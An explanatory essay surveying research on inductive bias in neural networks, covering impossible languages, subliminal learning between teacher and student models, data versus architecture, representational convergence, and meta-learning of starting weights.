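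In one test, a standard transformer trained to copy sequences of 2 to 10 tokens failed completely on sequences of 16 to 20. A different way of encoding positions, called Alibi, helped, and tuning its design helped further. However, Teney and colleagues tuned the design on sequences of up to 15 tokens, while the weights were trained only on sequences of up to 10.

The gains were larger on computer code than on English, which suggests that the standard design is closer to optimal for English than for code. It is still unclear whether a single design could be good at everything. Teney and colleagues tuned each design to one dataset at a time, and their networks were tiny compared with commercial models.

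### Impossible languages

Chomsky and others have claimed that languages no human could acquire are just as easy for language models to learn as real ones. If that were true, the models would have no bias relevant to language. Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training GPT-2 from scratch on altered versions of an English text collection. They trained several models on each version to measure the variation between runs.

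They altered the text in three main ways. In some versions, they shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed scheme. One scheme moves every other word to the front, so that "the cat sat on the mat" becomes "the sat the cat on mat". In other versions, they reversed all or part of each sentence. In the third kind, they put a marker showing the form of a verb a fixed number of words or tokens after the verb, which requires a rule based on counting. Linguists know of no human language with such a rule.

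Kallini and colleagues tracked the models' predictions throughout training. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more efficiently than the impossible versions and did worst on random shuffles. The random shuffles are weak evidence of a bias, because they destroy information and any learner would predict them less well. Fixed shuffles are stronger evidence because, like the shuffled faces in Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiment, they keep all the information. They show that GPT-2 learns some arrangements of the same information more easily than others.

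Later studies disagree about how widely this holds. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, extended the test to 12 languages. GPT-2 could largely distinguish each real language from its impossible counterparts, but it learned some impossible languages more easily than some real ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used a wider set of languages and alterations and found that GPT-2 learned most real languages about as easily as their altered versions. They conclude that language models don't share the biases that shape human languages.

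These results are compatible with a bias towards some word orders that only partly matches the human one. For example, a model that favours nearby dependencies could have difficulty learning heavily shuffled text, yet learn rules that count words as easily as rules that don't. The original experiments used only GPT-2 and only English, so they don't show whether other architectures would rank the same languages in the same order.

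### The same numbers, different students

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can acquire a trait from data that has no apparent connection with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as cats.
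2. Have it continue lists of numbers, and discard any output that refers to the animal.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

In many cases, the student names cats far more often than before. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a student that started from a different model generally did not. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same contrast with a skill instead of a preference. A student built on Qwen3.6 got better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a better teacher built on the same model. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5% after training on such answers, while a control scored 9.3%.

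Mathematics explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change d to its weights.

1. On any set of inputs, d changes the outputs by about Jd, where J is a table showing how strongly each output depends on each weight.
2. A student with the original weights has the same J. One step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss, changes its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd.
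3. The overlap between this change and d is a positive multiple of ‖Jd‖², which can't be negative.

So the student moves in the teacher's direction whatever the inputs are about, unless d left the teacher's outputs on those inputs unchanged. A student that starts from other weights has a different J, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Models therefore do not all learn the same thing from the numbers. The same list makes one model more likely to name cats and leaves another unaffected, because the link between the numbers and the animal depends on the model's weights. Blank and colleagues located such a link in a direction among a model's internal signals. Adding this direction to a model produced the preference, and students learned nearly the same direction. It also helped a model predict numbers from a teacher of its own kind, but directions found in OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting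 numbers from Qwen, a different model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly proposes that the link is as arbitrary as the behaviour of a random network, so only a student with similar internal structures can recover the trait from the numbers.

Shared weights are not strictly necessary, though. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what teacher and student had in common. The table shows the percentage of students that were more likely to name the animal than any control student was, with the median gain among those students, in percentage points, in brackets.

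| What teacher and student shared | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trained model | 97% (35.3) | 86% (9.6) |
| Initial weights, but not the order or choice of training text | 47% (6.0) | 37% (2.1) |
| Order or choice of training text, but not initial weights | 16% (1.9) | 48% (3.4) |
| Neither | 19% (0.8) | 37% (2.5) |

"Initial weights" here means the random weights before any training on text. Only students in the top row have the same weights as the teacher's original model when they start training on the numbers, and they show by far the strongest effect. Sharing only the initial weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo.

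Some of the signal is also less hidden than it seemed, because it lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, and this kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token instead of its finished lists, teacher-student pairs built on the same model had no consistent advantage over pairs built on different models.

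The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, though Tang and colleagues later produced it that way in a small Pythia model. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its replies when the instructions matched those used in training and 12.9% when it had no instructions, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

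Even a single model can respond differently to the same numbers at different stages of training. Tang and colleagues saved copies of Pythia as it learned from text, then used them as students. Numbers from a teacher built on a late copy generally affected early copies weakly and later copies more strongly. All the copies shared the same architecture and initial weights, so the difference came from what each student had already learned.

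## Does the bias stop mattering when there is enough data?

With enough data, learners with different inductive biases give the same answers on inputs like their training examples, provided none of them has ruled out the right answer. On unfamiliar inputs, the biases can matter as much after a billion examples as after a thousand. Some engineers make the stronger claim that, for large models, any reasonable learner trained on the same dataset ends up behaving the same way.

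### The case that only the dataset matters

The best-known statement of this view is *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (Betker, 2023), a post by an engineer who had trained image and text generators at OpenAI for almost a year. Betker wrote that nearly every model with enough weights and training time converges to the same point when trained on the same dataset. In his experience, large convolutional diffusion models made the same images as transformer-based generators. He concluded that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves, and that names like ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets. The post reports his impressions and contains no measurements.

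The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the post on his blog the following April. In a Hacker News thread about it, Betker explained that he was comparing only large networks with the same basic components, and that by "behaviour" he meant their typical responses. He agreed that architecture matters when one network lacks a component as important as attention.

Betker also offered a bet about four models that all reach the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The first pair would be a transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same collection of text. (Mamba reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it, instead of using attention to look back.) The second pair would be two transformers, each trained on a different collection. He expected the typical responses of the first pair to be nearly identical and those of the second pair to be quite different.

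The narrower claim is easier to believe, but it leaves plenty of room for inductive bias. Another participant in the thread objected that comparing only models that do equally well is somewhat circular. We would also expect models to agree first on typical responses, because the training text has so many examples of them. Fehlauer and colleagues found that even models differing only in their random seeds agree much more on common words than on rare ones.

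In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, and by a large margin. Building in knowledge helps over the length of a typical research project, but the advantage doesn't last because computing power keeps getting cheaper.

Sutton's essay is mainly about computing power and hand-built knowledge, and it doesn't imply that a learner needs no bias. One of the successes he cites is computer vision, where the networks that replaced hand-designed methods still had convolution built in.

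### Tossing a coin 100,000 times

Bayesian statistics provides an exact version of the idea that data outweigh bias. Suppose two people want to estimate how often a bent coin lands heads. Each starts with a prior belief, written Beta(a, b), which has the same effect as having already seen a heads and b tails. After h heads in n tosses, the estimate is

(a + h) / (a + b + n).

One person has a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), and the other firmly expects a nearly fair coin, Beta(50, 50).

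| Tosses | Heads | Estimate with the flat prior | Estimate with the firm prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.667 | 0.518 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.700 | 0.682 |
| 100,000 | 70,000 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The firm prior counts as much as 100 imaginary tosses. These make up 9% of the total after 1,000 real tosses but only 0.1% after 100,000, so the two people's estimates then agree to three decimal places.

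Data can outweigh a prior only if the prior allows for the truth. Someone who is certain that the coin is fair will still answer 0.5 after 100,000 tosses, just as a learner restricted to "and" rules will keep misclassifying papayas when the true rule is "soft or yellow". This is less of a problem for large neural networks, because their bias mostly favors some rules over others rather than excluding them.

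Now suppose there is a second coin, which nobody has tossed. Ann assumes both coins are bent in the same way, while Ben treats them as unrelated. Both have flat priors, so before any tosses they give the second coin a 0.5 chance of heads. After the first coin has landed heads 70,000 times in 100,000 tosses, Ann's estimate for the second coin is 0.7 and Ben's is still 0.5.

More tosses of the first coin won't make Ann and Ben agree about the second. They agreed about it until they saw data, and then disagreed because they generalise differently from one coin to the other. Only tosses of the second coin can resolve their disagreement. Likewise, in the two-weight model trained on the input (1, 2), repeating that example a million times would not change the model's answer on (2, −1), which depends entirely on the starting weights.

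So the data has to be of the relevant kind, as well as plentiful. A larger collection of photographs from the same source may still have no pictures of cats in spacesuits, even though it will have many more of cats on sofas.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

The experiment most often cited as evidence that data can replace bias comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. A ViT cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. It has very little of the locality and translation equivariance that are built into every layer of a convolutional network. It starts with no information about which patches are next to each other and has to learn that from the training images.

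Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs and ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, on random subsets of JFT, a Google collection of 303 million labelled images. With 9 million images, a ViT did much worse than a ResNet that needed about the same amount of computing, but with 90 million or more, the ViT did better. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

The trained ViTs had learned some of what convolutional networks have built in. They used similar numbers to represent the positions of patches that were near each other or in the same row or column. In the early layers, some attention was confined to small neighbourhoods, although some covered most of the image.

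But the ViTs overtook the ResNets, whereas the two designs would have performed equally well if the bias had simply stopped mattering. This suggests that convolution, which had helped at first, began to hurt performance. Another possibility is that these ResNets were a poor example of what convolutional networks can do.

Later comparisons support the second explanation. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, did as well as similarly sized Swin Transformers, or better, after training on a large dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images and compared them with published ViTs. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning and the estimated computing time for the original training on Google's TPU-v4 chips.

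| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Training time, core hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.4% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

The comparison is slightly uneven, because the ViTs had trained on an earlier version of the collection with about 3 billion images, and the NFNets were designed to run fast on this type of chip. But the accuracies are so close that neither design has a clear advantage. Smith and colleagues take this as support for Sutton, and say that computing power and data matter most for any "sensibly designed model".

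That qualification matters, as does Betker's about networks with the same basic components. Engineers have spent years discarding designs that do badly on tests like ImageNet. The designs that remain are therefore likely to score similarly on those tests, even if their biases differ in other ways.

Transformers and convolutional networks don't always end up performing equally well, either. *nnFoundation* (2026) describes models for three-dimensional medical scans. Its developers first compared the two designs after training them on 630,000 public scans. Larger transformers did substantially better than smaller ones, but larger convolutional networks brought no consistent benefit. The two designs also had complementary strengths on local and global tasks, so the developers kept a large transformer and a smaller convolutional network.

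For language models, *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Roger Waleffe and colleagues, 2024) comes close to testing Betker's bet. The study trained transformers and Mamba models with 8 billion weights on the same text, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The Mamba models matched or beat the transformers on many standard tests. They did worse on tasks that required copying from the prompt, such as finding someone's number in a phone book, because Mamba keeps a running summary of fixed size, which can't hold every detail. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

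So Betker was largely right about typical performance, but trillions of tokens did not remove the difference in copying.

### The same accuracy, different errors

Two classifiers that each label 90% of photographs correctly can disagree on up to 20% of them, if they never mislabel the same photograph. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't show that two models have learned the same function.

For example, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compares a ResNet and a ViT, both trained from scratch on images that combine features such as a digit and a colour. Both reached about 99.7% accuracy on combinations they had seen in training. The table shows their results on combinations they had not seen.

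| Dataset | Share of combinations in the training set | ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 80% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Coloured digits | 40% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| FunnySprites | 92% | 80.1% | 66.0% |

The 14-point gap on FunnySprites was not predictable from the nearly perfect scores on familiar combinations. More data of the same kind did not close it. A ViT trained on 120,000 FunnySprites images instead of 60,000 got only 57.3%. But the ViT did better than the ResNet on the coloured digits when fewer combinations were available, so neither architecture had the better bias for both datasets.

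Models can also reach the same label for different reasons. In photographs, an elephant's outline and its wrinkled skin both indicate the label "elephant", so a network can rely on either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for a ResNet trained on ImageNet.

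Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. When trained on these images, the same architecture chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture therefore doesn't force a network to rely on texture. Its bias matters much less when only one of the two rules fits the data.

Some much larger models have come closer to people in how often they choose the shape. Google researchers reported in 2023 that ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, did so 87% of the time. It differed from the original ResNet in size, architecture and training data, so this result alone can't show which of them accounts for the higher share.

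Tom Burgert and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also question the original test because it forces a choice between two conflicting features. They instead removed shape, texture or colour from images, one feature at a time, and measured how much accuracy fell. By this measure, convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, and newer architectures and training methods reduce that reliance. The 22% figure is therefore good evidence that the ResNet differed from people, but weaker evidence that it ignored shape.

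### Do models converge on one picture of the world?

A bolder hypothesis is that models become more alike even when their training data have nothing obvious in common. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and similar inputs usually have similar lists. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the representations of different networks are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

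Their main evidence came from comparing vision models with language models.

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each with a caption.
2. Give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and record the representations.
3. For each picture, find the ten other pictures with the most similar representations. Do the same for its caption among the other captions.
4. Count how many of the ten belong to the same picture-caption pairs, and average over all the pictures.

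One pair of well-known models shares 13.5% of their neighbours, whereas two unrelated models would share about 1%. Huh and colleagues found that this percentage tends to be higher for larger language models. If this trend continued far enough, the world would determine what a model learns, and it would matter little what architecture the model had or whether it was trained on pictures or text.

### How much of the similarity comes from the measurement?

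Gröger, Wen and Brbić, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, challenged part of this evidence at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. They started by asking why two random models that have never seen any data should have a similarity score above zero, according to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026). Their paper, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), identified two causes.

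The first is width. A wider model has more numbers in each representation, and when there are many numbers and few test items, some match by chance. This raises the scores of measures that compare all the items at once. Depth has a similar effect because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, while two 48-layer models give 2,304. Larger models can therefore look more alike without having learned anything in common.

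To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures. They then repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers, and noted the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. The corrected score is

(original score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the original score is below the threshold. An original score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35 shrinks to 0.08.

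They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. More capable language models are therefore closer to vision models in which items they place near each other, but there is little evidence that the two kinds of model arrange all the items in the same way. Gröger and colleagues say that this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. That seems fair, since Huh and colleagues relied mainly on nearest neighbours.

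In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raised a more serious problem with the nearest-neighbour measure. Among only 1,024 pictures, a vision model and a language model may both match a car with some other vehicle because there is nothing closer. In a larger collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Agreement between two vision models stayed stable, and agreement between vision and language also held up when they counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories, but not the finer arrangement within them.

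*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement does extend beyond local neighbourhoods. For each model, the researchers joined all the items into a single tree using the shortest possible connections. Better models increasingly agreed on which items to join, but agreed far less on the lengths of the connections. When a 1% difference between a connection's lengths in the two models removed almost two-thirds of the credit for it, less than 6% of the agreement remained.

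Koepke and colleagues had found that newer, stronger language models were no longer getting closer to vision models, but *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that they do keep getting closer if the captions are accurate and informative. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a language model's MMLU score and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for Wikipedia captions. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test. The best vision-language pairs shared just over 30% of their neighbours on the detailed captions, whereas two models of the same kind shared about 50%.

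According to *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), comparisons between language models need a further correction. Some models represent different captions of the same scene much more consistently than others, and this affects how similar they are to vision models. Correcting for it changes which models rank highest.

These studies support a partial convergence. Better models tend to agree more about which things belong together, but vision and language models still clearly differ, most of all in the details.

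### Why models become alike

Models may converge because they share training data, rather than because of the structure of the world. Many commercial models have trained on the same web pages. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of shared data in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* by training pairs of small networks and varying how many training examples they shared. In a separate experiment, both networks saw the same images of coloured shapes and digits, but one might learn to name the shape while the other learned to name the digit. Representations became more similar as the networks shared more examples or more of the task, and most similar when they shared both.

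A shared inductive bias can also make models alike. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) studies deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. Networks of different sizes, trained on different data, can end up with the same representations apart from a rotation. Most of the weights that minimise the loss don't have this property, but stochastic gradient descent finds weights that do, so the similarity between these networks comes from the optimiser's bias.

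Agreement doesn't show that models are right, either. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data* mentions a scientific research benchmark on which models often gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. The best models agreed with each other most. Checking one of these models against another would miss the errors they share.

### Fifty-nine models of matter

The MIT study *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of the coin argument because it separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs. It compared 59 models that work with molecules, materials or proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of letters and symbols, others used the positions of its atoms in space, and a few were general language models.

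The representations were similar across these formats, and models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately also had representations closer to those of the best model. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a similar result for seven models that simulate atoms. The measurement problems that Gröger and colleagues identified are probably smaller in the MIT study, because it used tens of thousands of structures for its main comparisons, took only the last hidden layer of each model, and relied largely on a neighbourhood measure of the kind whose results held after their correction.

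On materials like those in the training data, how similar two models were depended mainly on what they had trained on. For example, an eSEN model trained on the OMat24 dataset was more similar to a model with a different architecture trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on other data. But on molecules very unlike the training data, models with the same architecture resembled each other most.

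The coin example would lead us to expect this. The training data determined how to represent the familiar materials but not the unfamiliar molecules, so the architecture made more difference for the molecules.

The architecture had more influence when the molecules were unfamiliar, but nearly all the models did badly and their representations left out important chemical information. The built-in biases made models with the same architecture alike, but they didn't suit the new task. Edamadaka and colleagues recommend training on a much wider variety of structures, which would leave fewer cases where the architecture determines the result.

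The MIT study also gives a reason not to equate bias with architecture. Some of the models have rotational symmetry built in, so rotating a molecule changes their predictions only as physics requires. One version of a model called Orb lacks this constraint, but its developers trained it with a penalty that discourages predictions from breaking the symmetry. Its representations were close to those of the models with built-in symmetry, while those of a version without the penalty were not. An architecture without a particular bias can therefore do well because its designers put that bias into the loss.

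## Can the bias itself be learned from data?

Engineers can use data to give a learner much of its inductive bias, but the procedure that does this needs a bias of its own. The use of data to supply bias raises an objection to the idea that bias is independent of data. When McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, its starting weights were part of the learner, yet they came from training on a large body of English text. In the earlier notation, training on a dataset S₁ produces weights that become part of a new learner, which is then trained on a second dataset, S₂. The new learner is independent of S₂ but not of S₁. Perhaps every inductive bias comes entirely from earlier data in this way.

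### Fitting the starting weights

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means training on many tasks to do better on the next one. A common method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), searches for starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent are enough to learn a new task.

1. Pick a task and make a copy of the current starting weights.
2. Train the copy for a few steps on a few examples of the task.
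3. Measure the copy's error on other examples of the same task.
4. Adjust the original starting weights slightly, in the direction that would have reduced that error.
5. Repeat with another task.

In the two-weight model, training on the input (1, 2) can't change the answer on (2, −1). If the correct answer on (2, −1) was 6 in every earlier task, meta-learning will find starting weights that already give 6, such as (3, 0). If the next task is of the same kind and its one example has the label 5, training ends at (3.4, 0.8), which gives the correct answer on both inputs. But if the correct answer on (2, −1) is 1 in the next task, the fitted start is wrong by 5, while an unfitted start at (0, 0) would have been wrong by only 1.

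*Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes the starting weights found by MAML as a learned prior. Other meta-learning methods keep the weights fixed during a new task and rely on the network's memory. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* gives the example of training a network on tosses of many coins, each bent differently. The network's prior comes from those coins, unlike the priors in the earlier coin example. It should learn to estimate like the person with the flat prior if every degree of bend was equally common, and like the person with the firm prior if nearly all the coins were close to fair.

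Ordinary pretraining has a similar effect, even though it doesn't optimize the weights as a starting point for later training. It changes which functions a model learns easily in later training, which is why training on the same list of numbers could make one model name cats and leave another unaffected. *Injecting structural hints* (2023) deliberately uses pretraining as a source of bias. It trains a transformer on an artificial language with a single kind of structure, then measures how well the model learns English, Japanese and Basque from limited text.

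### 430 models

Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, tested whether fitted starting weights can make up for differences in architecture. They meta-trained 430 models of four kinds: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers, and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network). The meta-trained models took one training step on each new task, compared with up to 200 for the same architectures starting from random weights.

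One task used 16 objects that differed in colour, shape, size and pattern. The networks had to work out a hidden rule, such as "red and big", from a few labelled objects. When the objects were shown as images, networks with random starts were right 77.5% to 84.2% of the time after ten examples, depending on the architecture. With fitted starts, the range was 93.5% to 94.6%, so the architectures performed almost equally well.

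Another task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each network saw five examples of each of 20 characters from new alphabets and had to classify further examples. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Start fitted on all 30 training alphabets | Start fitted on 12 ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
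| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

Fitting on all the alphabets shrank the convolutional network's lead over the transformer from 62 percentage points to 5. When the earlier tasks came only from ancient alphabets, the lead was 34 points, so architecture mattered more when the earlier tasks were a poorer match for the new ones. These results call for some caution because the fully connected networks and the transformers each scored the same, to three decimal places, whether the earlier tasks came from all 30 alphabets or only the five European ones.

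In the third task, the networks had to learn the remainder when a number from 0 to 99 is divided by a hidden divisor. Models fitted on odd divisors did fairly well on even ones, but models fitted on divisors from 1 to 20 failed completely on those from 21 to 40. Even with a noisy example for every number from 0 to 99, their average squared errors ranged from 52 to 113, while always guessing the average remainder would give an error of roughly 80. All the architectures did worse with fitted starting weights than with random ones, even when both took a single training step. One LSTM produced curves like those of the small divisors it had been fitted on, although the new examples clearly didn't match them.

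Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with starting weights, except on tasks far from the earlier ones. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the role of the starting weights, because their method also fitted a separate step size for each weight, so some of the improvement comes from a better optimiser.

### Distilling a prior into a network

In work published in 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used MAML to give an LSTM a particular bias. They began with a Bayesian model that builds formal languages from simple operations and gives shorter definitions a higher probability. A formal language is a set of strings that follow exact rules, such as any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They sampled languages from this model and used them to fit the LSTM's starting weights over 25,000 rounds, with one language per round. By their measure,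 the LSTM then learned new formal languages from a few examples about as well as a Bayesian learner.

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that McCoy and Griffiths's method does not distil a prior. A Bayesian learner combines its prior with the data however long it runs, whereas fitted starting weights only determine where training begins. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the data. The networks overfitted when Well and colleagues trained them for longer. They also note that the theory connecting MAML with Bayesian priors assumes linear regression, which is far from this setting.

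They also object to the scoring, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. The LSTM got a perfect score on the language of a's and b's after training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 of each letter. But it predicted the wrong end point for strings with more than 38 a's. The Bayesian learner had found the correct rule, which works at any length.

Well and colleagues are right that the LSTM imitates the Bayesian learner poorly. But its starting weights are an inductive bias whether or not they amount to a Bayesian prior, and the researchers' results suggest that this bias was substantial. After training on only ten strings, each with at most four of each letter, the LSTM correctly placed the end of strings with up to 51 of each.

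Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found no sign that meta-trained networks had learned a preference for simple languages. The networks had instead acquired reusable mechanisms, such as counters. Meta-training on one well-chosen language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000. A separate comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, disputes the claim that the method lets networks learn English rapidly.

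### Brackets before English

A simpler approach is to train a language model on an artificial language first and on ordinary text afterwards. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, got the best results from strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, but the pairs may cross, as in "([{])}". A model with a billion weights that trained first on these strings needed 33% fewer training tokens, brackets included, to predict English as well as one trained only on English.

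The content of the early training mattered. In experiments, a smaller model learned English less well after training on random strings, and training on repeated sequences, such as "123123", didn't help. Too much training on brackets also did harm. Hu and colleagues suggest that a useful artificial language has nested structure, like English, and rules that transformers can extend to longer strings.

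Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trained small transformers on brackets or on text in English, German or Turkish, then discarded the parts tied to particular tokens and trained the rest on new English text. After 10 million words, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Compared with a random start, the best earlier training lowered perplexity by 45% for English, 37% for Turkish, 35% for German and 11% for brackets. Most of the early benefit therefore did not come from knowledge of English.

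They traced the benefit of earlier English training to an induction circuit, which completes repeated patterns. After "a b c a b", the circuit predicts "c".

1. An attention head in an early layer marks each token with the one before it, so the "c" carries the information "preceded by b".
2. When the model reaches the second "b", a head in a later layer looks for a token marked "preceded by b".
3. It finds the "c" and copies it to the output.

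Copying this circuit and the network's first layer into an otherwise random network gave 79% of the full benefit, measured after 30 million words of English. Fittschen and colleagues then built the circuit by hand, guided by measurements of the trained network but without copying its weights, and got 102% of the benefit. So the same useful bias can come from either training data or an engineer's design.

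The benefit was temporary, because networks that started from random weights formed induction circuits after about 15 to 30 million words. By 300 million words, earlier training on brackets was more useful than earlier training on English. Fittschen and colleagues also cite two less encouraging studies from 2026. One found that the gains from formal languages varied with model size, tokeniser and language, and the other found that early training on artificial data was no better than training on ordinary text for the same computing time.

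### Learning to learn needs a bias too

In these experiments, earlier data helped when the new task resembled the old ones in a way the learner could use. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a learner also needs a bias to discover from data how tasks resemble one another.

Their proof applies the earlier count to whole tasks. Suppose ten people each judge all eight kinds of oatmeal. Each person's judgements can take any of 2⁸ = 256 forms. A learner sees all the judgements of nine people and must predict the tenth's.

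1. Treat each person as an input, and that person's whole set of eight judgements as a single label.
2. This is an ordinary learning problem with ten inputs and 256 possible labels.
3. The learner has seen nine of the inputs, so 256 functions fit the data, one for each possible label of the tenth.

Even if the first nine people agree about everything, the data alone give no reason to expect the tenth to agree with them. In general, suppose there are N tasks, each with n inputs and k possible answers per input, and the learner knows m of the tasks completely. Then k^((N−m)n) ways of completing the remaining tasks fit what it has seen, and any given function is the next task in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them.

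The same counting argument applies to learning how to learn to learn, except that the labels are even larger. However many levels there are, a learner that does better than chance on some set of possible tasks has a bias that didn't come from its data. In MAML, part of this bias is the decision to use one set of starting weights for every task.

The theorem still allows a learner to benefit from experience. People's tastes are related, and a learner that assumes so can improve its bias by studying the first nine people. But a bias's past success supports its future use only if we already expect new tasks to resemble old ones, which is the same circularity Hume found in induction.

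### Evolution's starting population

We might still hope to trace every bias back to evolution, which began with organisms that knew almost nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues test this idea with a toy model. Each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function that takes a number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range, and there are no mutations. Each day brings one input, and a creature survives only if its function returns that input unchanged. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11.

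If every function is equally common at the start, one creature in 19 survives each day. After three days, all the survivors give the right answers for 4, 8 and 11, but still only one in 19 of them survives a new input on the fourth day. Selection has removed the creatures that failed on past inputs without making the rest any better at new ones.

A small initial bias changes this. Suppose 1% of the creatures start with the function f(x) = x and the rest have functions drawn uniformly from all the possibilities. Only about one in 6,859 of the rest survives the first three days, so f(x) = x then accounts for 98.6% of the population. About 98.7% of that population survives the fourth day. But if another 1% start with f₂ from the earlier example, which also passes through all three points, an input of 0 on the fourth day kills about half the population.

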